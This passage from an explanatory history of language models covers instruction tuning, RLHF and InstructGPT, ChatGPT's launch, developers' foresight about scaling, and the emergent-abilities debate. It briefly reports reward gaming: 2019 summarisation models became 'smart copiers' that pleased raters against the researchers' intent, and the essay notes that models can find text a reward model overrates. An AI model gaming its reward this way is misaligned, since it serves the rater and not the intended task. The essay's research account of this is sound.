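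The second team cast doubt on this within weeks. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) started from the GPT-2 paper's hypothesis that a model learns tasks from accidental demonstrations in its training text. They asked whether deliberate training could produce the same effect in a smaller model. 36 volunteers from 8 countries wrote over 2,000 prompts for a public collection, and the team trained on a large part of it. They encouraged variety, and one prompt has the user pose as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two questions.

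Their model, T0, had 11 billion parameters. When neither model was given examples, it matched or beat GPT-3, which was sixteen times as large, on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task T0 had not trained on. Fine-tuning improved even a 3-billion-parameter version on new tasks, whereas it had made Google's 8-billion-parameter model worse. Sanh and colleagues found this surprising and offered two explanations. Their model had first learned to fill in missing words, which often prepares a model for fine-tuning better than pure next-word prediction does, and their prompts were more varied. They didn't test which was right.

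They also tried ten wordings of one task on GPT-3, using the same questions each time. With nine of the wordings, GPT-3 did barely better than guessing. Before instruction tuning, then, users had to know how to phrase a request, and removing that need was a large part of what the training did.

### Learning from human preferences

Instruction tuning relies on datasets with known answers, but many requests, such as one for a story about a bear at the beach, have no single correct answer. OpenAI therefore used people's judgments, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short clips.

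In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human preferences to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Raters picked the best of four continuations at a time. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

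The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which skipped the irrelevant opening of an article and copied whole sentences from the rest. The team had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had given them no instructions about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Raters preferred these summaries to ones people had written. Ziegler and colleagues had not planned for this result, which showed that the method trains a model to please the raters, whose preferences may differ from what the researchers intended.

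A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and kept in much closer contact with their raters. Raters preferred Reddit summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate people's summaries. The models also summarised news articles nearly as well as people had, without any training on news.

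Both papers give the reason for working on instructions, though neither is about instructions in general. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". By autumn 2020 OpenAI had the goal and most of the method for training models to follow instructions. Christiano, who led this research there, argued that autumn that the company would have a much better product if GPT-3 tried to help its users instead of predicting web text.

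### InstructGPT

The result was InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. A reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. The team trained a second model, with 6 billion parameters, to give each response a score that fits these rankings.
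3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned GPT-3 responded to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and training made high-scoring responses more probable.

The reward model turns the scores r of two responses, A and B, into a probability that a person would prefer A:

p(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. The training error is −ln of the probability the model gave to the response the person ranked higher, so it is 0.13 if that was A and 2.13 if it was B. Only the difference between scores matters. Ranking nine responses yields 36 such pairs, so it uses a contractor's time efficiently.

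In the third step, the model might discover strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. To discourage this, the team subtracted a penalty from each score:

R = r − β ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model in training assigns to its response, p_old is the probability the model from the first step assigns to the same response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, for example, a response that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.46 points. The team also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because without it the model got worse at certain reading and translation tests.

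For the first step, OpenAI wanted to train on requests from its customers, but they seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly, so the contractors had to write the first ones themselves. In January 2021, OpenAI released an early model trained only on demonstrations, and most of the later prompts came from customers' requests to that model.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt, chosen by the team in a small competition, with examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where answers should come only from a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its responses and GPT-3 in 41%.

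In the best-known result, raters preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The 2020 scaling law predicts a pretraining loss about 45% higher for a model that much smaller. The smaller model was surely worse than GPT-3 at recalling facts and reasoning, but it was better at doing what people asked. Ouyang and colleagues open their paper by observing that making models bigger doesn't in itself make them better at following a user's intent.

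These figures may be biased, because contractors who had supplied the training data also did most of the judging, and many of the test requests came from customers already used to an early InstructGPT. The team checked for both problems and found similar results with a separate group of raters and with requests written for GPT-3. It is less clear whether other people would share these preferences, since even the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

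The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, with about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to each of these models nearly 80% of the time. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification or question answering, which dominate academic datasets because they are easy to score. More than half were for brainstorming or open-ended writing. The academic teams had shown that instruction following carries over to new tasks, but they hadn't anticipated which tasks people would request.

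Some of InstructGPT's faults came from its training. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed many factors but did not predict the outcome. The team suspected this happened because they had told raters to reward humility. The model also treated false premises as true, offering several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

### Other languages and code

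InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs, even though more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little of it concerned computer code. When given a request in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT started writing the story in French. When given a question about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT wrote a paragraph with a nearly correct explanation.

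These are examples the team selected, not measurements. GPT-3 answered the question about the program roughly half the time, and InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. Still, Ouyang and colleagues called the result exciting because it suggested the model had learned a general notion of following instructions. Leike, one of the team's leaders, later wrote on Twitter that they still didn't know why it worked.

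The transfer to other languages may seem less strange in hindsight. GPT-3 could already translate, so it must have represented French and English sentences in partly similar ways. Training that changed how it treated requests in one language would then affect the other. The summarisation models trained on Reddit posts had also worked on news articles. But this argument is easy to make once the result is known. The model could have learned to follow only English instructions, and its tendency to answer in English suggests that the training did partly tie the behaviour to English.

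### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

ChatGPT followed at the end of November 2022. OpenAI trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT, but on conversations. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (*MIT Technology Review*, March 2023) that the company had few expectations and nobody there was prepared for a hit. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, said staff saw it as a "research preview". It was a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and they hoped the public would help find its flaws. The scientist Liam Fedus said they didn't want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

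Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, was even less confident. He admitted to the same magazine, in remarks that Business Insider reprinted, that he "didn't know if it was any good". It gave him wrong answers to factual questions, and he worried that people would find it boring.

These recollections date from after the launch, and a company may like to describe its success as accidental, but they fit what OpenAI did at the time. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reports that in mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, under the name "Chat with GPT-3.5". Some of them were confused, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model. If OpenAI had expected a sensation, it would probably have allowed more time and chosen a better name.

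The staff misjudged public demand more than they misjudged the model. They knew it could follow instructions, because they had trained it to do so and had sold access to similar models for almost two years. They may have underrated it because they were used to such models and had already seen a better one.

### How much is already there after pretraining

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that one way to think of InstructGPT's training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. OpenAI's reason was that the training took less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. If this view is right, instruction following is largely a matter of elicitation, and developers could in principle have found it in GPT-3 much earlier. But the small amount of training can't settle the question alone, because a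 short course of training might teach a new ability if the ability is simple enough. Researchers were still working on the question in 2026.

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger version of the claim, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They had fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and obtained a capable assistant. Another group got similar behaviour without fine-tuning, by putting a few examples of good responses in the prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reasonably objects that such results show that superficial methods work to some degree, but not how much of the change is superficial.

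Critics have pointed out that models keep improving on many tasks over extensive further training, which would be odd if they needed only a change of style. The hypothesis also never defined what it means for a model to "have" an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring this by roughly the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model's parameters. If a short program is enough, the model already contains most of what the task requires.

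The researchers applied this to mathematics, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They also compared checkpoints of two models from before pretraining, after pretraining and after the later training. Pretrained models could reach strong scores, but sometimes only with long programs. After the later training, far shorter programs could reach the same scores. On this evidence, both sides are partly right, because pretraining makes strong performance possible and later training supplies information that is hard to add in any other way.

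Many pretrained models still need more than a plain request to do a task. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a small model, released by the French company Mistral in December 2025, that treats an instruction as text to complete. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that pretrained models do not reliably follow instructions without examples. Its experiments ask models for random answers in stated proportions. The researchers had to show the pretrained models three worked examples first, because otherwise they couldn't have told whether a model was unable to do the task or hadn't understood the request.

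They also found that instruction tuning can make a model worse at following some instructions. When they gradually added the changes from instruction tuning to a pretrained model, its answers moved further and further from the requested proportions.

It is hard to tell from recent models what pretraining alone provides, because the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that such text can't be ruled out in the training data of recent pretrained models like Llama, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it. A pretrained model from 2026 that answers a question politely may have learned this from ChatGPT's answers. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 had no such source, so their failures are better evidence about pretraining on human text.

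### Which parts were foreseen

Developers foresaw instruction following better than the other abilities discussed so far. McCann and colleagues described this kind of ability in 2018, and OpenAI's researchers were working on the method by 2019. By autumn 2020, more than a year before the InstructGPT paper, they were aiming to make GPT-3 helpful to its users. The research on summaries had also given them good reason to expect that a small model trained on preferences could outperform a much larger one without such training.

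An aim is still weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast, because it cannot turn out to be wrong. OpenAI would also probably have said less about this aim if the training had failed. The teams' expectation that the ability would extend to new tasks was riskier, and it held up well. InstructGPT's developers could not explain why the ability also extended to French and code.

Developers did not reliably know how large a model had to be to benefit from instruction tuning. Google's results suggested well over 8 billion parameters, but T0 benefited at 3 billion, and OpenAI's raters were happy with a model of 1.3 billion. These figures don't contradict one another, because the three teams used different data and tests, but they do show that there was no single size at which models became able to follow instructions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes instruction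 tuning as standard practice in training many language models.

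## What developers have said about how much they foresaw

Developers aimed for instruction following, but users discovered chain-of-thought prompting by chance, so how much the developers foresaw depends on the case. One common reading of the record is that researchers who focused on scaling up models correctly expected general abilities to result. Another is that new models repeatedly surprised their developers. A third is that developers can predict a model's average performance but not its particular abilities.

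Most of the evidence comes from a small group of people who worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, some of whom have supported more than one interpretation. They mostly gave their accounts after the abilities had appeared, but a few emails from 2016 and 2017 have since become public, and these only partly match the later accounts.

### The bet on scale

The scaling hypothesis is the fullest statement of the first reading. Gwern gave a strong version of it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay written after GPT-3 appeared. According to the essay, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and "more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

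For language models, the argument rests on how much a model may have to work out to predict the next word well. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, gave an example in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. In a story, Mary leaves an item in a room, and Chuck takes it away without her seeing. To predict the words that describe what Mary thinks, a model has to keep track of what she knows. Ilya Sutskever made the same point that year with a detective novel that ends just as the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a reader has to solve the crime.

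Gwern's essay works through this argument with rough figures for the loss, in bits per character:

| Loss | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| 2 | To write sentences that make some sense |
| 1 to 2 | To sound human for a few sentences |
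| 0.7 | To predict text as well as a person |

The first improvements are large and easy, but they become smaller and harder. A model that always calls a character named Janelle "she", instead of guessing between "he" and "she", improves its average by less than 0.02 bits. Remembering that a character has died improves it by even less. To get from 1 or 2 bits to the human level, a model therefore has to stop making a huge number of rare mistakes. Many of these mistakes involve common sense or reasoning, so Gwern concludes that the last bits are the most valuable.

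This is a good reason to expect reasoning at some level of loss, but a developer couldn't use it to predict which level, or whether an affordable model would ever reach it. Gwern admits that the argument had never been convincing before GPT-3 because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Training might have needed more text than exists, or the models might have stopped improving. Gwern had suspected that returns were already diminishing and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

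The essay asks whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answers "Not that I know of." It then projects that a successor with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. Gwern doesn't know what such a model would learn, and knows of nobody who does. (The essay also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but this compares a figure in bits with one in nats. In nats the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter, so a large gain in few-shot learning came with a smaller change in loss than the essay suggests.)

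The best-known case for the first reading is that developers foresaw the direction of progress and, roughly, the kind of ability that would result. It does not claim that they foresaw thresholds, and it describes GPT-3's few-shot learning as "unpredicted".

### The mystery box

Samuel Bowman, who was at New York University and Anthropic, argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that a laboratory training a larger model than any before it can be "justifiably confident" of getting valuable new abilities. But the laboratory can say little about which abilities it will get, so he describes it as "buying a mystery box".

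His evidence starts with the first three GPT models, whose designs hardly differ except in scale. GPT-1 could label short texts but generally couldn't write coherently, while GPT-3, which took about 20,000 times as much computation to train, was useful for a wide range of tasks. A developer comparing the designs would have found almost no clue to what the larger model could do.

Extrapolating from smaller models is not much more reliable for a single task. Bowman cites results on 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. As models grow, scores rise gradually on some tasks and abruptly on others. On still others, they stay flat, fall or go up and down. A forecaster would have to guess which pattern a task will follow.

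Bowman's two main examples are weaker than this general argument. He writes that OpenAI seems to have discovered GPT-3's few-shot learning on practical tasks only after training the model. That must be true in the sense that developers can't test a model before training it, but GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of few-shot learning.

He also dates the discovery of chain-of-thought reasoning to several months after GPT-3's broad release. AI Dungeon players found it earlier, in July 2020, though the discovery still came from users rather than OpenAI.

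His paper also contains evidence for the first reading. In spring 2022, two years after GPT-3, 51% of the language researchers surveyed agreed that some important problems would require experts to build in strong assumptions, such as a universal grammar. They doubted, in other words, that scale alone would be enough. The people who bet on scale in 2019 took a position that many of their colleagues rejected, which makes their success more impressive.

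### Predictable averages, unpredictable particulars

Ganguli and colleagues had combined the two readings a year before Bowman, arguing that the loss is predictable but that specific abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". Amodei was a co-author, as were Jared Kaplan, who led the research on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Some of the people with the best claim to have foreseen the benefits of scale therefore endorsed the view that specific abilities are unpredictable.

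The paper explains why companies would spend so much on models whose abilities they can't foresee. A large model is a safer investment than most research because its loss falls predictably and better results on many tasks tend to follow, though Ganguli and colleagues describe this link as loose. An investor needn't know which product will benefit, only that some probably will.

They add that a model can remain unpredictable after training, because an entire area of competence may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask about it. To illustrate this, they gave Anthropic's models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built to score this risk.

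The model was also biased. When the descriptions mentioned race, its false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 for COMPAS. The researchers wrote that nobody should use a language model for this task, and they chose the task for that reason. An ability that most people would not want had improved as the models grew larger, although no one had trained them for it.

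In his 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei repeated the paper's comparison with average and daily weather. He said that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that specific abilities are "very hard to predict". He gave arithmetic and programming as examples from his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The comparison explains how a smooth average can hide sudden changes, but it probably makes developers sound better informed than they were. Someone who knows the average July temperature can't say how hot next Tuesday will be, but does know what quantity to predict and roughly what range to expect. Developers in 2019 had no list of the abilities a model might acquire. The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect, because warm days come and go, whereas larger models usually keep the abilities of smaller ones. It was therefore fairly safe to predict that the number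 of abilities would grow.

### What Amodei remembers

Amodei expected a lot from scale and is unusually open about what surprised him. He told Patel his view formed gradually between 2014 and 2017. In his first job in AI, at an American laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, his task was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He tried more layers, longer training and more data, and saw "very consistent patterns". At first he assumed these held only for speech, but then saw them in robotics and the computer game Dota.

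In December 2017, a team at Baidu reported that error falls predictably with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. So at least some researchers knew about this pattern more than two years before OpenAI's paper on it.

Amodei also wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he showed to only a few people. By his account, he argued in it that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot, including the amount of computation, the amount and quality of the data, and a training objective rich enough for the model to keep learning from it. In 2023 he said he still hadn't published the memo.

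He described the memo again in a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), and the two descriptions don't quite match. His 2023 list includes the size of the model and whether its design suits the structure of the data. His 2026 list leaves out both and adds the length of training. In 2023 he placed the memo around the time of the paper that introduced the transformer, which appeared in June 2017. In 2026 he again dated it to 2017 but said that GPT-1, which was released in June 2018, "had just come out".

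These are ordinary slips of memory and give no reason to doubt that the memo exists, but they show why a recollection can't replace the text. Amodei says the memo wasn't about language models in particular, so it is unlikely to have forecast few-shot learning or chains of thought.

His accounts of when he became convinced also vary. He discussed it in the two interviews with Patel, in a 2023 talk published by the investment firm a16z, and at a Council on Foreign Relations event.

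| Account | Period | What he says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, 2023 | 2014 to 2017 | His view of scaling formed; GPT-1 then "solidified" it for language |
| a16z, 2023 | 2019 | GPT-2 was the moment that gave him confidence |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2019 and 2020 | His group at OpenAI was among the first to recognise the scaling hypothesis |
| Patel, 2026 | 2019 | He thought he saw something, but it was "a 50/50 thing" |

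All four could be true if his confidence grew over several years. Still, he told the a16z audience that with GPT-2, his group believed predicting the next word "absolutely has to work", which is much more confident than even odds. He may have meant that models would certainly keep improving but had only an even chance of reaching human level. If he meant the same thing both times, the even odds are more believable, given hindsight bias.

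Amodei has described several surprises too. In the a16z talk he said that GPT-3's programming in Python "really surprised" him. The programs were simple, but OpenAI had made no special effort to teach the model to code. It had scraped the web, and Amodei estimated that only 0.1% to 1% of the text was Python. He told Patel the same year that he had never expected models to hit a wall at reasoning or programming, but he could have expected them to program eventually without expecting it of GPT-3.

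When he first saw GPT-3, he felt that models had "grasped the essence of language", and he wondered whether reinforcement learning would now be a better investment than more scale. He told Patel in 2023 that he "was not prescient" about this, because larger models had kept improving. But reinforcement learning has been central to progress since 2024, so his 2020 guess looks better now than it did in 2023. He had also thought that different mental abilities might share one secret and appear together, but models learned them at different times.

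In 2026 he said that progress from the level of a clever school student to that of a professional had gone "about as I expected", give or take a year or two. He added, "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code." He may have meant how far programming has advanced beyond other skills, or how important it has become as a use of AI. Either way, he claims to have foreseen the pace of progress better than the field in which it would be fastest.

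In 2023 Amodei told Patel that in two or three years a person might talk to a model for an hour and find it much like a well-educated human. In 2026 Patel agreed that this had come true but said he felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a model could also do large parts of office work. Amodei had warned in 2023 that models might reach these thresholds at different times, so the mistaken inference was Patel's. It is an easy mistake to make, since people who can hold such a conversation can usually do office work too.

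### What Sutskever wrote at the time

Some of OpenAI's internal emails became public through its legal dispute with Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018. OpenAI (2024) chose some of them to publish, with parts blacked out, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In several, Sutskever was writing to Musk, a wealthy backer he had reason to impress. But he wrote them before he knew how things would turn out, so they are better evidence of his expectations than any interview.

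According to Amodei, Sutskever told him just before OpenAI started, in 2015, that the models "just want to learn" and that researchers only have to remove the obstacles. In February 2016, Sutskever sounded much less sure that this was enough. He wrote to Musk, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and added that large computing clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". He listed learning without labels and transferring knowledge between tasks among the unsolved problems, and said that the field was doing "pretty badly with language". Pretraining on text later led to major progress on all three.

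By June 2017 he had come to favour scale, writing that 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. In July he argued that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. He wanted to increase OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. This is good evidence for the first reading, since it shows a serious bet on computing power almost a year before GPT-1.

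It wasn't yet a bet on language models. The June email calls self-play "a key path to AGI". In self-play, programs improve by competing with one another, so each always faces an opponent at its own level. The published updates cover Dota, a robot hand and defences against images altered to fool a classifier. They don't mention predicting text, or the sentiment unit that Sutskever and two colleagues had described in April. Language models may have been among the unnamed "few more cool smaller projects" in the June email, or in the redacted passages.

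The July email also says that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas". One was how a system could learn to count, use that to learn to multiply, and then solve word problems. Another was how it could apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. Sutskever expected that, with enough hardware to run the experiments, "the right algorithms will be found".

Gwern's essay attributes a similar view to DeepMind, that computing power is mainly a tool for finding the right algorithms, and contrasts it with OpenAI's. If the essay is right about OpenAI in 2020, the company had changed its mind within three years. Sutskever's defenders could reply that the transformer and pretraining on varied text were the missing ideas, and that he was right to expect someone to find them. But nothing in the emails suggests he knew what they would be.

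He also said that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots, though none able to pass the Turing test. By July 2020 convincing chatbots arguably existed, but none of the other advances had happened. He also expected OpenAI to "completely solve" the problem of altered images by the end of August 2017, but it did not. He was making a funding pitch, so he may have been less sure than he sounded.

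### Where the readings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when each claim is matched to a level of foresight. Bowman's first point is that models predictably become more capable with investment, so he agrees with the believers in scale about the direction of progress. Gwern concedes in the essay that the thresholds at which abilities appear are hard to predict, as those who stress surprise argue. On these two levels, the first two readings differ mainly in emphasis.

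Gwern calls few-shot learning unpredicted, and Bowman implies much the same. But the GPT-2 paper anticipated this kind of ability in 2019, and it is better evidence than either later account. Gwern's and Bowman's view is better supported on how well few-shot learning would work in GPT-3, which nobody is known to have forecast.

In interviews, the bet on scale and the bet on text prediction tend to sound like one idea. They are separate in the 2017 emails, where Sutskever was confident about hardware and looked mainly to games and simulated worlds for general abilities. The success of language models therefore vindicates him less than the interviews suggest, at least for the period before GPT-1.

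In 2017 Sutskever expected AI to be winning programming contests by 2020, but that year his OpenAI colleague Amodei was surprised that GPT-3 could write even simple Python. Sutskever had predicted the ability years ahead, but he got the date wrong, and nothing in his emails suggests that he expected the first signs to come from a text predictor that had picked up some code from the web. An OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the leading university contest in September 2025, about five years later than he had expected.

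## Whether sudden jumps in ability are real or come from the measure

People who think particular abilities are unpredictable often point to graphs in which a score stays near zero as models grow and then climbs steeply. If such jumps are real, a developer can learn little about what a larger model will do by testing small ones. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford argued that most of the jumps come from the way people score answers. Later experiments have shown that each side was right about some cases.

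### The definition and the first examples

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, "not present" means that a model does no better than guessing, so a score that rises steadily from 30% to 90% as models grow doesn't count as emergent.

They collected dozens of cases from earlier papers. These are some of them, with the smallest model in each family that showed the ability:

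| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

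Extending a line through the scores of small models, the usual way to make predictions, doesn't predict a jump. Suppose that models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all score 25% on a test with four options. A line through these points gives 25% for 16 billion too, and the scores give no way to tell at what size this will change.

The WiC benchmark shows how developers can be misled when scores stay flat as models grow. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because the model reads only from left to right. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

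The evidence that abilities jump suddenly is weaker than it looks on the graphs, because most model families include only a few sizes. Gopher's jump on MMLU, for example, is between models with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the score might have climbed steadily in between. Wei accepts this in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), but points out that the climb still couldn't have been predicted from the flat part of the curve.

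The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by whether scores on them had jumped and found no clear pattern by type of task. To their surprise, relatively few of the jumps were in arithmetic and mathematics.

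They had also considered whether the scoring was responsible for the jumps. On six tasks they measured the loss on the correct answers, and in all six it was already falling at model sizes where accuracy was flat, so the small models were improving in some way that accuracy didn't show. But on three tasks where BIG-Bench also gives partial credit, the partial-credit scores jumped too. They concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

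### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), thought the measure explained much more of the apparent jumps. Their argument uses the same product rule that makes long chains of reasoning fragile. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and errors are independent, a model with accuracy p per token gets the answer right with probability p¹⁰.

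| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds only about 3 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 25. A plot of exact matches therefore shows a long flat stretch and then a jump, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

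The argument can also start from the loss. The probability of a correct token is e to the power of minus its loss, so the chance of an exact ten-token answer is

p(exact) = e^(−10 × loss per token)

If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, this formula can still produce a curve that looks like a sudden jump.

A small test makes the flat stretch look flatter. A model that gets 0.1% of answers exactly right will probably score zero on 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability. Testing only a few large models makes the rise look steeper.

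Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same answers in two ways. As model size increased, exact accuracy on the longer answers jumped, while edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to correct an answer, improved smoothly. When they used many more questions, even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than they would have by chance.

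Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run most of the other models in the dispute, so they looked at published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the jumps Wei had identified there appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This fits the explanation that the jumps come from the measure, but both measures are very common, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use them. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that BIG-Bench has tens of thousands of combinations of task, measure and model family, so some jumps may be due to chance.

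Finally, they created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any:

- One set of networks compressed small photographs and reconstructed them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff shot up.
- Another set classified handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose smoothly, but the chance of getting every digit in a group right rose abruptly.
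- Small transformers that classified handwritten characters behaved in the same way when they had to get several in a row right.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that it created the jumps in language models. The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities even if some of the reported ones are mirages. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

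The formula can also be used to estimate how much of a jump the scoring explains. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Since −ln 0.08 is about 2.5 and −ln 0.8 is about 0.22, the total loss on an answer must have fallen roughly elevenfold while the model grew thirteenfold. The estimate is rough because some sums are harder than others. Over the same range, the 2020 scaling law predicts a fall of only about 18% in the average loss on all text. The improvement in addition may have been smooth, but it was far steeper than the general trend, and strict scoring doesn't explain that difference.

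### Why an all-or-nothing score can be the right one

Many tasks don't allow partial credit. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23, where the user wants 38 and 37 is no use. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) argues, on the other side, that 376 is surely a better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. But counting wrong digits doesn't measure closeness very well, because 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, yet 376 is off by 2 and 978 by 600. Wei seems right that any scheme of partial credit is somewhat arbitrary.

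The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the Stanford team's mathematics but rejects their conclusion. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can reach increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning has many similar thresholds, since one wrong step can ruin everything after it. If only entirely correct answers are useful, the model's usefulness really does jump, even though the underlying improvement is gradual.

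Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the jump. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior member of the Stanford team, told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li of Northeastern University replied that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which measures will show a jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth measure could forecast exact scores, though he would consider such a forecast very significant.

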